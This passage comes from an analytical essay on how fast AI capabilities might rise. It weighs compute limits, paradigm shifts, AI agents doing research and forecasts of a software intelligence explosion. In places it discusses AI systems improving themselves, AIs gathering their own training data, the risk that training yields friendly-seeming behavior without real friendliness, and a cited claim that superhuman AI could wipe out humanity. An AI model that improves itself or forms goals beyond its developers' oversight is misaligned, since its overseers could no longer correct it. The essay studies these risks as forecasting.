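Pope's conclusion still holds because it depends on the size of the waste. If OpenAI had put all of its 2024 research and development compute into final runs, those runs would have been about ten times larger, or five to six times if experiments use chips half as efficiently. GPT-4.5 is also roughly guessed to have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its improvement was close to the existing trend. A one-time tenfold gain is far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

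Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs contribute to AI research, with a sharp upward bend around the time they contribute more than people do. The spending figures support this, because a company gains more from a better searcher when more of its compute goes into looking for recipes. Pope's other route to a fast takeoff is an AI that gathers its own training data, for instance by running biological experiments and learning from the results faster than human scientists could. Pope expects both routes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance, but considers the data route riskier, because models get their values mostly from their data.

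Pope's arithmetic does not cover possible gains from making better use of existing text. Models train on a large share of everything people have written, and a model that became much better at judging and combining what it had read might improve quickly with little extra compute. Pope would probably answer that people became generally capable by expanding what they learned from, over centuries of science, and that a model would also need new data to master a new field. That seems plausible for experimental sciences but less so for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check results without new observations.

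### A designed recipe and an undesigned mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, defend a narrower comparison of AI training with evolution. They write in the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, that gradient descent and natural selection both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior".

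This argument holds even if the two processes work at different speeds and produce different results. People write the loss function and choose the data, but neither specifies which internal mechanism the network will use. For example, people designed every detail of the recipe for the small transformers that learned modular addition by rotating angles, but it took researchers considerable work to find out what training had built. A company can therefore engineer every part of its recipe and still not know what its model is trying to do.

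Yudkowsky and Soares think the differences between the two processes make this worse. Natural selection had to store its results in about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive, and could gain only a handful of bits of information per generation. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and actually being one was a simple way to do that with few genes. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns in a model, so it can produce friendly behavior without producing anything like friendship.

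Yudkowsky and Soares also concede a difference that supports the engineering analogy. Natural selection can try whole new ways of building an organism, while gradient descent only sets the weights within a fixed structure of operations that people chose. That structure limits how many steps a model can do in a row before it produces its next token. The limit is about 500 for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, which has 126 layers with about four sequential operations in each. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore guess that the models of 2024 were vast collections of fairly shallow patterns. Reasoning models get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, and by August 2025 they thought that AI had become somewhat less shallow.

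Byrnes expects hard problems with the resulting AI's goals whether or not humans design its learning algorithm, and doesn't claim that human design would be safer. Pope is more optimistic and argues that developers influence a model's values through the data they choose, while swapping one optimizer for another would hardly affect how nice the model is. Pope also expects most alignment methods to keep working, after ordinary adjustments, when developers change the training recipe, except those that depend on a network's internal structure, such as reverse-engineering its circuits. These are mostly expectations, and Pope urges researchers to test them by combining alignment methods with new recipes and checking for interference.

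That dispute is unsettled, but it is mainly about what goals an advanced model would have and matters less for how fast models will improve. The studies of individual skills suggest that a process can make steady overall progress even if it builds mechanisms nobody designed, unless a mechanism that appears late in a large run makes many others possible.

### How much of the outer loop is guesswork

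The engineering analogy also has a weakness, because developers often don't know why their changes work. Most of the constants in Reflection's formula for the learning rate and weight decay were fitted to the results of sweeps, and Yang and Hu's team found the settings for its 6.7-billion-weight model by random search. A note in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many software improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". One of Byrnes's commenters added that machine learning is unlike aircraft design because it already relies on massive automatic search, and that models had improved enormously while the training algorithms changed little.

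Byrnes's way of counting bits puts a limit on how much trial and error can contribute to a design. Picking the best of N options supplies at most log₂ N bits. The 467 random draws for the 6.7-billion-weight model therefore supplied about 9 bits, and 100 ablations with a yes-or-no result would supply at most 100. People supply the rest of the design when they decide which options to test. The transformer takes far more than 100 bits to describe in full, so no plausible number of blind trials of this kind would have produced it.

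People can also learn more from a failed run than the fact that it failed. They can look at a loss curve, suspect the attention scores and add a fix, as Marin did partway through its 32-billion-weight run. They can also replace a whole part of the design at once, whereas natural selection can only change organisms through stages that each survive. The outer loop is therefore a lot more directed than evolution, even though developers mostly accept a change because a score improved, without a full explanation of why.

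### Steady engineering

If progress comes from people finding many small improvements, abilities should rise about as fast as research effort and compute allow. Pope's argument fits this view, since it leaves no large hidden reserve of gains for an AI to release. Progress could still become very fast if research effort itself grew quickly. This could happen in a software intelligence explosion, where AIs improve AI software, which produces better AI researchers, who improve the software again. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, estimates that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one year.

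Forecasters often summarize this feedback with a number called r. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. In the simplest version, the speed of research is proportional to efficiency, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. For efficiency to double, total research must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the work goes twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling. So

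time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. Suppose the first takes six months:

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Third | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 24.0 |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain, so a modest error in r can change a forecast from accelerating progress to progress that fizzles out.

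### Rare changes of paradigm

Byrnes expects a jump for a different reason, set out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Some people think machine-learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Paul Christiano, for example, suggested in 2018 that about 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the state of the art within three years if they had 2017's software tools, hardware and data. Others think every method leaves a long list of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

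Byrnes leans toward the former view and thinks the history of language models supports it, because Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms have improved only modestly since the transformer. Byrnes also expects a new kind of AI to replace language models eventually. If researchers quickly get close to the limits of any new method, that AI could go from barely working to very powerful in a short time. The jump would be even more sudden if, as Byrnes expects, the new method needed very little compute and didn't get its abilities from training data, because developers could then test changes far faster than they can now.

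Byrnes calls this evidence weak, and past changes of method don't settle the matter. The largest was the transformer, which had about a 91-fold advantage over the LSTM at the compute in use when it appeared in 2017, according to an extrapolation from the MIT experiments cited in Forethought's review of scale-dependent algorithms. But the advantage kept growing with compute, so companies gained it over years of bigger training runs. The shift to reasoning models clearly sped up progress, but it produced nothing like a takeoff. Both methods needed a lot of compute and data, so they may be poor guides to a method that needs little of either.

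*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) gives reasons to expect both faster and slower change. Learning algorithms transfer to new tasks much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both. An AI that discovered a much better learning algorithm inside a data center could therefore probably apply it widely. But today's models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about them. A newly invented method would have no such material, and Forethought calls the burden of making up for this a "paradigm tax". It expects the tax to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating.

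### Compute as the limit

Gundlach and colleagues found that most measured efficiency gains came from a few changes whose benefits grew with scale. Epoch AI draws a different lesson from this. If the finding holds, forecasts that credit past gains to research effort overstate what researchers could achieve without larger training runs. Forethought's review used an earlier version of the MIT figures to compare efficiency gains with growing and fixed compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

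In its later work on data, Forethought notes that halving the rate of progress at fixed compute would also halve r. That would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.6, moving it from the accelerating column of the table to the slowing one. Forethought concludes that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

Epoch AI also points to a correction that raises r. Many forecasts assumed that software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, but its own best guess is about 10-fold. On balance, its newsletter still considers an explosion less likely than it did before, but gives roughly a 15% chance that, after automation, software would improve 100,000-fold in a single year.

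The limit might also not hold. Researchers could find many improvements that work at any size, or a few that scale exceptionally well. Much recent progress may also come from data, in which case AIs might speed up progress just by building better practice tasks. Epoch AI suspects that finding enough such improvements would be hard, because otherwise people would already have found them. Forethought adds that larger runs may reveal whole classes of improvements that nobody can detect at today's sizes, so an explosion that began after another large increase in compute might go further than past progress suggests.

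The question also matters for regulation. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If most of that fall depends on bigger runs, a cap alone would stay effective for longer, and restrictions on research would be less necessary.

### AI agents in the outer loop

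AI agents now do part of the outer loop's work. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. An internal test measured whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On the steady-engineering view, these figures mean that the usual process has more workers, and progress should speed up as agents do more of the work. They are weaker evidence of a change of paradigm, because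 writing code and choosing the next experiment within a project don't require inventing a new kind of learning algorithm. If compute is the limit, agents can use chips better but can't replace larger runs, and in Anthropic's own scenario of full self-improvement, compute alone sets the pace.

### Evidence that would separate the views

The MIT experiments are too small to show whether the gap between old and new training recipes stays constant or widens near the frontier. Larger versions would help most, with old and new recipes trained at several sizes closer to the frontier. A constant gap would favor steady engineering, because improvements would then be worth about the same at any size. If the gap kept widening, much of the progress would depend on continued growth in compute.

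The history of discoveries gives a less direct test, and people interpret it differently. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team at the University of Chicago reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter replied that researchers had first developed the three largest advances on the team's list at tiny scale, and that the team's experiments gave no evidence on the question. Both could be partly right if researchers can develop an idea at small scale but can confirm its value only in a large run. A useful record would list every improvement a lab tried, the scale at which it first looked promising, and the scale at which the lab could be confident in it. Labs have such records but rarely publish them.

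*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article from Epoch AI, argues for testing the rival positions directly. A lab could give similar research teams the same staff and AI tools but different amounts of compute, then test all the improvements they find at full size and compare the results. If the team with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, compute would be a weak limit. If most of its discoveries failed at full size, compute would be a strong limit.

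Data needs a separate test, because better data could keep progress fast even if algorithms improved more slowly. Forethought expects data to become harder to improve once it is better than what top human experts can provide, since developers would have to create it from scratch. Progress should then slow in the areas that reach this level first. Forethought says that if areas already close to this level haven't slowed down, the effect is probably small.

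A new paradigm is the hardest kind of change to test for in advance. If the new method needed little compute, it might first appear as a small program that learns a wide range of tasks from far less data than a transformer needs. Training budgets and benchmark trends for language models would not help predict it.
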